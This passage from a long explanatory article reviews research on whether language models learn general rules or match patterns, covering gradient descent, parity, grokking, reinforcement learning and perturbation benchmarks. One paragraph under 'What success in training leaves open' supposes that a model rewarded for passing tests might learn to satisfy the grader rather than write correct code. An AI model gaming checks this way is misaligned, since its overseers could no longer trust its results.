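The exact version resolves the objection about input-dependent weights. But Bell and colleagues point out that because those weights are now constants, the kernel must contain almost everything the network has learned. They found that a training example's influence was not proportional to its distance from the new input, and that most of the contributions reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation. They suggest that a network mainly learns to transform its inputs, leaving only a trivial calculation.

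This makes the kernel reading much less informative about pattern matching. Computing its measure of similarity requires the network's parameters at every step of training. Someone who wants to know whether the network uses resemblance or a general rule still has to find out what its layers compute.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to large language models, which developers generally train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Bell and colleagues say their approach allows adaptive step sizes, but Courtois and colleagues could not derive a version of Domingos's theorem for Adam.

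### Networks that found the rule and networks that didn't

Courtois and colleagues tested what this kind of learning can do. In one task, each input had 64 positions, two of which contained a 1, and the network had to determine whether the middle position lay between them. Comparing inputs by ordinary distance doesn't work, because two inputs equally far from a third can have different answers. The researchers trained a small network by plain gradient descent on 1,024 examples, and it classified all 2,016 possible inputs correctly. Its gradients separated inputs with both 1s on the left, both on the right, or one on each side, which is the distinction the task requires.

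A harder task was to fill in a shape from its outline. A simple method is to scan each row of the image and colour a pixel if the number of border pixels so far is odd. A standard image network trained on 10,000 shapes achieved 99.8 percent overlap with the right answers and handled some tricky new shapes. On a much more complicated shape, the overlap was 51 percent, so the network had evidently not learned the general method.

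The researchers then built a network whose structure suited a one-dimensional version of this task. When its layers were wide enough, it learned the exact method from rows with ten border points and made almost no errors on rows with twenty. Slight changes to the structure, such as widening one filter, stopped it from learning the exact method.

Courtois and colleagues conclude that their results seem to confirm Domingos's view that networks are "little more than a sophisticated kernel machine" interpolating between known data, but the results don't support this well. Domingos's theorem covers the network that solved the 64-position task completely, so being a kernel machine in his sense cannot explain why other networks failed. The image network was also trained with a more complicated optimiser than the theorem covers. The experiments show that a network can have a structure capable of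 carrying out the right method and still not learn it.

### What gradient descent can learn in principle

Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that gradient descent is not, in general, restricted to pattern matching. Their result concerns stochastic gradient descent that uses one example at each step. If some algorithm can learn a type of problem from examples in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length), then some neural network of polynomial size, trained this way, can learn it about as accurately in a polynomial number of steps.

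The proof uses a highly artificial network. Abbe and Sandon choose its initial parameters so that training it carries out the other learning algorithm. Some parts of the network do the algorithm's calculations, and training leaves them unchanged. Other parts serve as memory, because each training step changes particular parameters in a controlled way. The parameters don't change when the network already predicts an example correctly, so the construction uses random bits to prevent this from distorting what the network learns.

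The starting network contains a procedure for learning but not the answer to the problem. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that gradient descent by itself can produce only pattern matchers. It has little bearing on language models, which start from random parameters rather than a carefully designed learning program. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to train this way.

Universality can fail when each step averages over many examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that the result depends on how precisely the computer calculates the average gradient. If the batch contains b examples and the allowed error is ρ, training can imitate any learning algorithm that works from examples as long as bρ is less than 1/8. For a batch of 1,000, that takes about 13 bits of precision. When the batch is very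 large compared with 1/ρ², training can do no more than a statistical query algorithm, which learns only from approximate averages over the data.

This gives a precise meaning to the claim that training captures only statistical regularities. A statistical query algorithm can still learn many general rules. In Majority, for example, the answer is whether most of the bits are 1s. Each bit matches the answer more than half the time, and the algorithm can detect this from averages. Learning is difficult only when a rule has almost no effect on any average the algorithm can query.

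### Parity, easy to compute and hard to find

The standard example of such a rule is the parity of a hidden set of bits. Someone secretly chooses some of the d positions in a string, and the answer for each string is whether those positions contain an odd number of 1s. A learner sees only the strings and their answers. Once the positions are known, computing the parity is easy enough for a finite automaton.

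Finding the positions is also easy with algebra. Suppose there are three bits and the answer is "odd" for 100, 110 and 001. The first example shows that position 1 is in the hidden set. The second shows that position 2 is not, since otherwise the count would be even. The third shows that position 3 is in the set. Every example gives an equation, and Abbe and Sandon note that slightly more than d random examples are usually enough to solve for the whole set.

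Gradient descent has trouble because a nearly right guess is no more accurate than a bad one. If a guess includes one position too many, it gives the wrong answer whenever that position contains a 1, which is half the time. A guess with one mistake is therefore right half the time, and so is a guess with ten.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) compares the average gradients that a network would get for different hidden sets of bits. It proves that their variance is at most G²/2ᵈ, where d is the number of bits and G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. For 30 bits, 2ᵈ is more than a billion, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever set is correct. The bound holds for any network design. In the paper's experiments with around 30 bits, a network that could represent every possible answer did no better than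 guessing within a reasonable training time.

Adding a tiny amount of noise to the average gradient makes parity impossible to learn in practice. Abbe and Sandon proved that, with noise whose variance can be as small as 2^(−n/10) for n bits, gradient descent on the average over all inputs needs at least 2^(n/10) steps to do noticeably better than chance. Their specially constructed network can learn parity because it learns from single examples rather than from their average.

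They also trained an ordinary network, starting from random parameters, to say whether images with 169 squares had an odd or even number of black ones. It learned its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. "Memorisation" fairly describes what that network learned. But the mathematical result applies to any learner that has to find the hidden set from approximate averages, not just to systems that match by resemblance. It even applies to a learner that would use the rule perfectly if it knew the rule.

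### How intermediate steps change the problem

Parity is much easier to learn when the training examples include intermediate results. Suppose the hidden positions are 3, 8 and 20, and each example gives the running parity after each of them. The first result always equals bit 3, while any other bit matches it only half the time. Whether the parity changes at the second step depends only on bit 8, and whether it changes at the third depends only on bit 20. The learner can therefore find one position at a time by comparing 30 candidates, instead of choosing among a billion possible sets.

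Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a similar advantage in an image task. Each input was a group of pictures of sloping lines, and the answer was whether the number sloping one way was odd or even. A network trained only on the final answers made no progress once the groups were large enough. It did much better when they also trained it on the slope of each line, even with 2,500 training steps instead of 20,000.

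*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a corresponding result for transformers. Gradient-based training has great difficulty finding a random parity from the final answers alone, but a transformer can learn it efficiently if it is also trained on the intermediate steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a better learning bound for the parity of all the bits when the model writes out its steps.

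Step-by-step traces also help learning algorithms other than gradient descent. When some of the answers in the data are wrong, simple algebra no longer works, and *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that the best known algorithm for learning parity from final answers then takes time 2^(O(d/log d)). Traces make the problem tractable. According to *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), sufficiently detailed steps make it possible to efficiently learn any yes-or-no function that a computer can compute efficiently.

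Models can also learn from written steps and later do without them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity with chain of thought, then learn to give the answer in a single step as training gradually removes the written steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a transformer with log₂ k layers, where k is the number of hidden positions (ten layers for 1,024 positions). Without intermediate results, no iterative method of the kind the paper considers can beat chance with a polynomial number of examples and queries.

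In these proofs, the finished transformer computes a rule that training on final answers alone would almost certainly not have found. So what a network can learn by gradient descent depends heavily on the examples and their order, as well as on the update rule. But producing the correct steps requires the hidden positions, so the examples have to come from a source that already has them.

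## How training shapes behaviour

Knowing how developers trained a model allows some predictions about its behaviour, but doesn't settle what kind of program it has become. Data variety, model size and training length all affect whether the model memorises its examples or finds a rule. The data also affect which mistakes it keeps making.

### Simple statistics come first

Language models tend to learn simple statistics before complex ones. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, published copies of each model saved at many points in training. The researchers generated one set of artificial text by drawing tokens at random at their training-data frequencies, and another in which each token depended only on the one before it.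 They then measured the saved copies' loss on both.

The loss on both kinds of artificial text reached a low point after roughly 64 to 256 training steps, slightly earlier for text based on single tokens than for text based on pairs. It then rose until about step 1,000, perhaps because the models' predictions had begun to rely on more structure than the artificial text had. After that it fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer the statistics of the artificial text from the prompt. In the 12-billion-parameter model, predictions for the text based on pairs did not improve over the course of a passage until after step 8,000.

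"N-gram program" describes Pythia at step 200 much better than the same model later in training. But what a model learns later can still be a form of matching. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains with two or three states, using a new random chain for each sequence. The best way to predict the next state is to count how often each state has followed the current one so far, adding one to each count. If state 1 has occurred eight times in a two-state chain, and state 2 came next six times, the best estimate of the probability of state 2 is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.7.

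The transformers began by giving every state the same probability. They then predicted each state from how often it had occurred in the sequence, and after a long plateau they switched quickly to counting pairs. The finished networks did this with a version of the induction head that takes into account all earlier occurrences. When the researchers changed the training data so that counting single states was useless, the networks learned to count pairs much faster, apparently because the simpler solution was no longer delaying the better one.

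Models learn grammar in a similar order. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text. At each stage of training, they tested whether the models gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They split the test pairs by whether the phrase containing the contrast had appeared word for word in the training text.

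For five of the six constructions that suited the test, the models reached 80 percent accuracy sooner on phrases that appeared word for word in their training data than on unseen phrases, but the gap then narrowed. The seen phrases probably also contain more common words, which may explain part of the difference. The later improvement on unseen phrases is harder to explain by memory of those phrases. Muckatira and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ruzzetti and colleagues, which found that how common the words are has only a small effect on fully trained models' performance on grammatical tasks.

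### Grokking

Some small networks learn a rule long after they have memorised their training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on half of all the division problems modulo 97, with each number represented by an unrelated symbol. It got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but showed almost no ability to solve the others until step 100,000. It needed close to a million steps to solve nearly all of them.

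The delay before a network generalises depends on the amount of training data. On a task about combining rearrangements of five objects, when networks trained on 25 to 30 percent of the data, removing one percentage point made them take 40 to 50 percent longer to generalise. On some other operations, the networks never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised its examples, even when it trained on 95 percent of all the problems.

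Nanda and colleagues followed the process inside their modular addition network. Since they knew which five frequencies the finished network used to add by rotation, they could check how well earlier versions did with only those frequencies, or without them. They found three phases, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data:

| Epochs | Inside the network | On new sums |
|---|---|---|
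| 0 to 1,400 | It memorised the training examples | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method gradually formed | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution faded | Sudden improvement |

The network therefore had a working rule well before its answers reflected it. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that continually shrinks the parameters. Once both solutions fit the training examples, weight decay favours the one with smaller parameters, in this case the rotation method. Their networks generalised only with weight decay or something else that discouraged overfitting. With enough training data, they generalised without delay.

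*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) generalises this into an account in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), the account correctly predicted that networks could also "ungrok", or return from the rule to memorised answers. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run, and found that random noise in training also helped networks to generalise.

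Networks do not always memorise before they generalise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division. They separately measured how long each size took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information. Smaller networks often learned the rule with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the examples. Grokking appeared at roughly the model size where memorising became faster than generalising.

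Larger networks memorise much faster. Song and Ye estimated that their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. When the training answers would fill a fraction f of that capacity, memorising them took about 12.07 × exp(11.1f) epochs, which is about 37 epochs for a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 for half. Using formulas like this one, they predicted that no size of network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. They tested the primes 197 and 199, and none of the sizes they tried grokked consistently.

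It is less clear whether large language models grok, because they see most of their training text only about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They report that its benchmark scores rose well after its loss on related training text had levelled off, with a longer delay for mathematics and programming than for common-sense questions. Muckatira and colleagues object that Li, Fan and Zhou trained each copy further before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone. A low loss on a passage also doesn't prove that the model memorised it, since a model that had learned general regularities would predict it well too.

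### The number of training tasks

Variety in the training data can push a model from memorised solutions to a general method. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how much variety this takes. Each prompt contained up to 16 input-output pairs related by y = w · x plus noise, where w and x are lists of eight numbers. The transformer had to predict each output from the pairs before it. Each w counts as one task, and the researchers varied the number of training tasks from a handful to about a million.

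A version with single numbers shows the two strategies a model could learn. Suppose training included only two tasks, w = 1 and w = 3, and a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2.4) and (2, 4.8), which fit w = 2.4. The model has to predict y for x = 3.

- A memorising model weighs its two stored tasks by how well they fit the prompt. With a noise variance of 0.25, w = 3 comes out about nine million times as likely as w = 1, so the model predicts 9.
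- A model using ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates w from the prompt as Σxy/(Σx² + 0.25). This gives 12/5.25, or about 2.29, and a prediction of 6.9.

The true answer is 7.2. The memorising model matches new tasks to similar stored ones, and it makes errors on tasks that fall between them. Ridge regression stores no tasks, and its estimate is slightly low because it assumes that w is probably not very large.

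With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising model. With more tasks, it came closer to ridge regression. The researchers found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training examples per task generally made the transformer more like the memorising model below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it. For a smaller transformer, the threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. When the researchers doubled the length of w from 8 to 16 numbers, and again to 32, the threshold only about doubled each time, although the space of possible tasks grew exponentially.

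The memorising strategy had the lowest possible loss on the training tasks throughout. Above the threshold, the transformer solved new tasks, but its training loss was slightly higher than it could have been. A model that aimed at low loss and could achieve it would have used the memorising strategy. Gradient descent does not require the trained network to represent the loss or pursue it.

### Loss against complexity

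Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, derived a formula for which strategy will appear. In one of their three settings, the transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next ball. It can memorise the urns used in training and work out which of them the draws came from, or it can count the draws and ignore the training urns. If N is the number of training steps, the formula for the log odds in favour of memorising is

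η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is how much lower the average loss is with memorising, and ΔK is how much more complex memorising is. Complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that carries out the strategy. Nobody can compute this exactly, so the researchers estimated it by compressing the code and data each strategy needs, taking the smallest file size and raising it to a fitted power β. Memorising needs a list of all the training urns, so ΔK grows with their number. The constants α and γ describe how quickly evidence from the data builds up.

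Early in training, N is small, ΔK dominates and the simpler strategy wins. If training goes on long enough, the advantage in loss can outweigh the complexity. Setting η to zero gives the time when memorising takes over:

N = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the difference in complexity would make the takeover come four times as late.

The researchers fitted only α, β and γ for each setting, using saved copies of the transformers from 11 training runs, and then predicted the transformers' outputs without examining their parameters. In regression tasks like those of Raventós and colleagues, the formula explained 97 percent of the variation on average. It also reproduced the finding that wider networks memorised more. The result is impressive, but it was easier to achieve because two known strategies accounted for nearly everything the networks did in these settings.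 Nobody has a list of the strategies available to a model trained on the internet.

Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers often went from a general method to a memorised one, the reverse of grokking. In modular addition, both solutions fit the training examples, and weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights, whereas with a limited set of urns, memorising predicts the training data better, so longer training can favour it. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, where Raventós and colleagues had expected none. Models therefore do not always begin as pattern matchers and later learn rules. Internet text should push language models towards general methods where it contains many versions of a task, and towards memorising where it repeats a few. However, Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to count the tasks in such text.

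### Traces of common text

Even when a model has learned a general procedure, its accuracy can depend on how common the task and the answer are. In one test, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Tom McCoy and colleagues, asked models to form an acronym from either the first or second letters of a list of words. The two tasks are equally easy for a program that can pick out letters, but people rarely form acronyms from second letters. The accuracy of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed significantly between the tasks, even after the researchers controlled for how probable the words and answers were.

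Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced such effects without removing them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports the same kind of tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 often did better than earlier models, most clearly at swapping certain words with the ones before them. Another task was to decode a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet (with a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu"). o1 got 92 percent right when the decoded text was very probable, but only 47 percent when it was very improbable. It also tended to write more tokens before answering when the answer was improbable.

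o1 seems to decode the cipher imperfectly and fill the gaps with likely text. This explains its results better than exact decoding or guessing does. A program that shifted each letter correctly would do equally well on any text, which o1 did not. A model that ignored the cipher and guessed plausible text would almost never get an improbable answer right, yet o1 did so 47 percent of the time. Suppose the model's decoding favours the correct but odd string "cbt" over "cat" by 4 to 1, while its training favours "cat" by 100 to 1. The combined odds are 25 to 1 for "cat", so the model gets it wrong. If careful working raised the evidence for "cbt" to 1,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 10 to 1 for "cbt".

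On this reading, more reliable reasoning should shrink the effect of common text, and the small effect that remained would appear mainly on strange inputs. The o1 figures date from 2024, and several generations of models have followed, so the figures are better evidence of what kind of error to look for than of how often current models make it.

### Reinforcement learning and Chan's argument

These results all concern training a model to reproduce given data. Reinforcement learning also follows gradients, but it rewards success instead of agreement with a text. The AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues in *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* that this makes the label "pattern matching" outdated.

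Chan thinks Bender and Koller's argument has a lot of validity but should be updated, partly because much of the meaning of words lies in their relations to each other. For example, "justice" doesn't refer to a physical object, and someone can learn a good deal about postage stamps from their connections with letters, payment and delivery. Models trained only on text also recover much of how colours relate to one another.

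Her other reason is that developers now train models in a fundamentally different way. For example, xAI used half of Grok 4's training computation for reinforcement learning. She says such training makes models goal-oriented, leads them to explore sequences of actions that were not in the pretraining data, and gives them some grounding through the consequences of what they do. She still holds that current models lack grounding in fundamental ways compared with people.

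Chan's second reason undermines the argument that a model only matches patterns because it only learned to predict text. When a program has to pass tests, the reward depends on whether the program works, so repeating a common human mistake brings no reward. The resulting method could still be pattern matching, because reinforcement learning can train a system either to respond to a situation by its resemblance to earlier successes or to follow a general procedure. The amount of computation spent on reinforcement learning doesn't show which of these a model has learned.

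### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Exploration is limited because a model can be rewarded only for answers it produces. Suppose a toy model with one parameter w gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). When the right answer is in the training text, a step of gradient descent changes w in proportion to 1 − p. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for producing the right answer and 0 otherwise, the average change is proportional to p(1 − p). This is p times the first figure, so it is half as large at p = 0.5 and a hundredth as large at p = 0.01. As p approaches zero, so does the average change, and the model learns almost nothing.

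In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and overtook them. The researchers concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to use solutions they could already produce.

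An invented example with two problems shows how both results can hold at once:

| Model | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average, one attempt | Average, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| After | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The training has made the model more dependable on problem A and all but stopped it from finding the solution to B.

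Success after many attempts can also overstate what the original model could do. If an answer is a whole number between 1 and 100, random guessing finds it within 200 attempts 87 percent of the time. A fair comparison therefore requires checking the reasoning as well as the answer.

Several replies argue that reinforcement learning can add abilities under the right conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds real gains when the training problems are just beyond what the model can already do reliably. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) argues that models learn new skills by combining old ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which orders the problems as the model improves, can extend its abilities beyond those of the base model. This fits the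 arithmetic of the toy model, because success on easier problems can raise the chance of success on harder ones until some attempts at the harder ones succeed and can be rewarded.

Part of the dispute comes from the word "present". Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle any model could produce any solution that fits in its context. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It would produce the whole solution about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training raises the chance of each step to 99 percent, the model succeeds more than a third of the time. It seems reasonable to call that a new ability, even though training only made existing steps more reliable.

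The dispute also matters less than it might seem for whether "pattern matching" is an accurate description. Even if reinforcement learning only selects among methods that pretraining produced, those methods could include general rules as well as matching.

### What success in training leaves open

Training a model with rewards doesn't by itself show that the model pursues reward, although Chan's word "goal-oriented" could suggest that it does. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model could learn to write correct code, to write code that passes those particular tests, or to work out what the grader checks and satisfy it. If the tests catch every fault, all three earn the same reward. A model could come to pursue reward, but establishing that requires evidence of how it behaves when these aims conflict.

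Good results in training also don't guarantee good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Raventós and colleagues tested their transformers on tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. A transformer trained on 32 tasks did much worse than ridge regression on these new tasks, though it was nearly perfect on the ones it had seen. After training on 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression. But the weights in the new tasks were about as large as those in the training tasks, so the result doesn't show how the transformer would do with weights a hundred times as large.

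## Tests of whether models fail the way pattern matchers would

Researchers can't tell which method a model uses just from knowing how it was trained, so many test the finished model. They can rewrite a problem so that it looks less familiar but can still be solved the same way. A model that answers by resemblance to its training examples, or by swapping fragments that were used in similar ways there, should do worse on the rewritten problem, while a model that applies a general method should do about equally well on both versions.

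But a drop in accuracy can have other causes:

- The new version may be harder in some other way, for example because it uses bigger numbers.
- Small slips add up. Someone who gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 200-step calculation without a mistake only 13 percent of the time, even if they know the method perfectly.
- The model may run out of room for its answer, or the problem may have no answer.
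- The difference may be due to chance, especially in a test with only a hundred problems.
- The model may have memorised the original problem and also know how to solve it. The drop then shows that memory helped with the original, but not that the model lacks the method.

Success is also hard to interpret, because published tests often end up in the training text of later models. The most informative tests are ones where a pattern matcher would give a particular wrong answer.

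### Long multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks that need many steps: multiplying long numbers, solving a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two that are side by side (from 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4). GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew.

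The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when they also trained it to write out its working. Training it for much longer, at a cost of about $50,000, made no difference.

Some of the evidence points to pattern matching. Parts of a product are easy to get without doing the full multiplication. For example, the last digit of 347 × 68 must be 6, because 7 × 8 is 56. Dziri and colleagues calculated which digits a model could get from such shortcuts, and the models learned these shortcuts. The intermediate calculations in problems the models got right had also appeared more often in the training data than those in problems they got wrong, though the common calculations may simply have been easier. When GPT-3 correctly multiplied four-digit by two-digit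 numbers, a size it hadn't trained on, its written working contained at least one mistake 82.3 percent of the time, so the written steps cannot fully explain those answers.

Dziri and colleagues also offer a second explanation, that errors build up. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, and recovers from an earlier mistake with probability at most c. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

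sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

The first term accounts for staying right, and the second accounts for going from wrong to right. Over many steps, this upper bound approaches c/(c + ε). If ε is 1 percent and c is 0.1 percent, the chance of a right answer is eventually at most about 9 percent.

This argument applies to anything that makes occasional mistakes, including a tired clerk who knows the method, so it gives no reason to prefer "pattern matcher" to "unreliable calculator". The result also depends heavily on c. If a model checked its work and corrected half its mistakes at each step, the limit would rise to 98 percent.

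The scores in *Faith and Fate* are out of date because they come from models that predate reasoning models, but very long calculations remained difficult for much newer systems. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on problems with reasoning depths of 15, 127 and 255. Without tools, Sol solved all ten of the shallowest problems and Opus solved six, but accuracy collapsed for both at the greater depths. When they could write and run code, both solved all ten shallow problems and were much more reliable on the deeper ones than they had been without tools. The models could evidently work out what to compute, but had trouble carrying out hundreds of exact steps themselves.

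### School problems with the details changed

Other tests keep a problem the same size and change its details. GSM8K is a public collection of school maths problems that developers have long used to test models. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a variation that turns the problems into templates and varies the names and numbers (*GSM-SEM*, 2026).

The Apple researchers also added irrelevant clauses. An invented example is: "Mara picks 12 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. Four of Tuesday's apples are green. How many apples does she have?" The answer is 36. A model that has learned that every number in a school problem usually matters might subtract 4 and answer 32, which is the kind of specific mistake we would expect from a pattern matcher. One added clause reduced accuracy by up to 65 percent, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure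 Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

The evidence from changing names and numbers is weaker. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a statistically significant effect in only 8. GSM-Symbolic is based on just 100 problems, and on a test of that size, a model with a true accuracy of 90 percent will score below 87 or above 93 about a quarter of the time by chance. The new versions of the problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the decline in several models. Only two of the 20 seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

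Distracting context also affects later models less. When *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* added it to the same 100 problems, performance collapsed only for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. On average, accuracy fell by 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models with openly available weights did far worse, and some scored zero on certain transformations. All the models coped fairly well with substituted words. The large drops came from distorting the text or its layout, for example by writing it in columns that run alternately down and up. On that version, accuracy fell to 65 percent for Gemini and to about 1 percent for Qwen3, an open model. These drops are better evidence of difficulty reading the problems than of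 weakness in mathematics, because a model that can't read a problem can't show whether it knows how to solve it.

### The Tower of Hanoi and the dispute over output limits

The best-known test of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, Apple, June 2025), which gave reasoning models four puzzles in a range of sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.

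Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they were usually well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped.

Claude was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them. This fits the idea that models depend on familiar examples. But Lawsen (2025) points out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require a search through many possibilities.

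Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, also found that the Apple team had wrongly marked models as failing on River Crossing puzzles that can't be solved. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The team later dropped these cases but noted that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards.

His other main objection concerns output limits. Each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, and the models could write up to 64,000. That is enough for 12 disks, which need 4,095 moves, but not for 13. However, the models already failed at around eight disks, where a solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. He quotes one model's stated reason for stopping, "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that with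 eight disks, the models typically made a wrong move around move 40 of 255. Output limits therefore don't explain the main result.

A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the results either. If each move had a 98 percent chance of being right, the first mistake would come after about 50 moves on average, which is roughly what the researchers observed. But a model with that error rate would complete the 31 moves for five disks only 53 percent of the time, and Claude was nearly perfect there. Either each move gets harder as disks are added, or the models had learned the short solutions in some more specific way. The second would be a form of pattern matching, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

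Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. This shows they could produce the right algorithm, but it is weak evidence against pattern matching, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and a model could have recalled the program.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although they kept each answer short by asking for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, the model still struggled from about eight disks upward. In River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take nearly 200 trips. The solvable puzzles it found hardest had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, one pair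 can simply ferry the others across, returning each time for the next, whereas a boat for three allows far fewer valid solutions. The model could therefore follow a routine for a long time, and having to search for a solution was a bigger obstacle than length.

These results, too, are from models that developers have since replaced. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a quirk of training and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro still did well on block-stacking problems after the researchers disguised them. The length of its output grew in proportion to the number of steps, as expected if it worked through the problem instead of recalling a solution.

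### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which pattern matching predicts a particular mistake. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original riddle, there are ten peaches, seven are taken away, and you now have seven because you are the one who took them. In the altered version, three are taken away and you have seven, which is ordinary subtraction.

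The researchers gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

| | Correct on original riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8 percent of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models responded as if the riddle still contained a trick. To test for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked them to continue it. Models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

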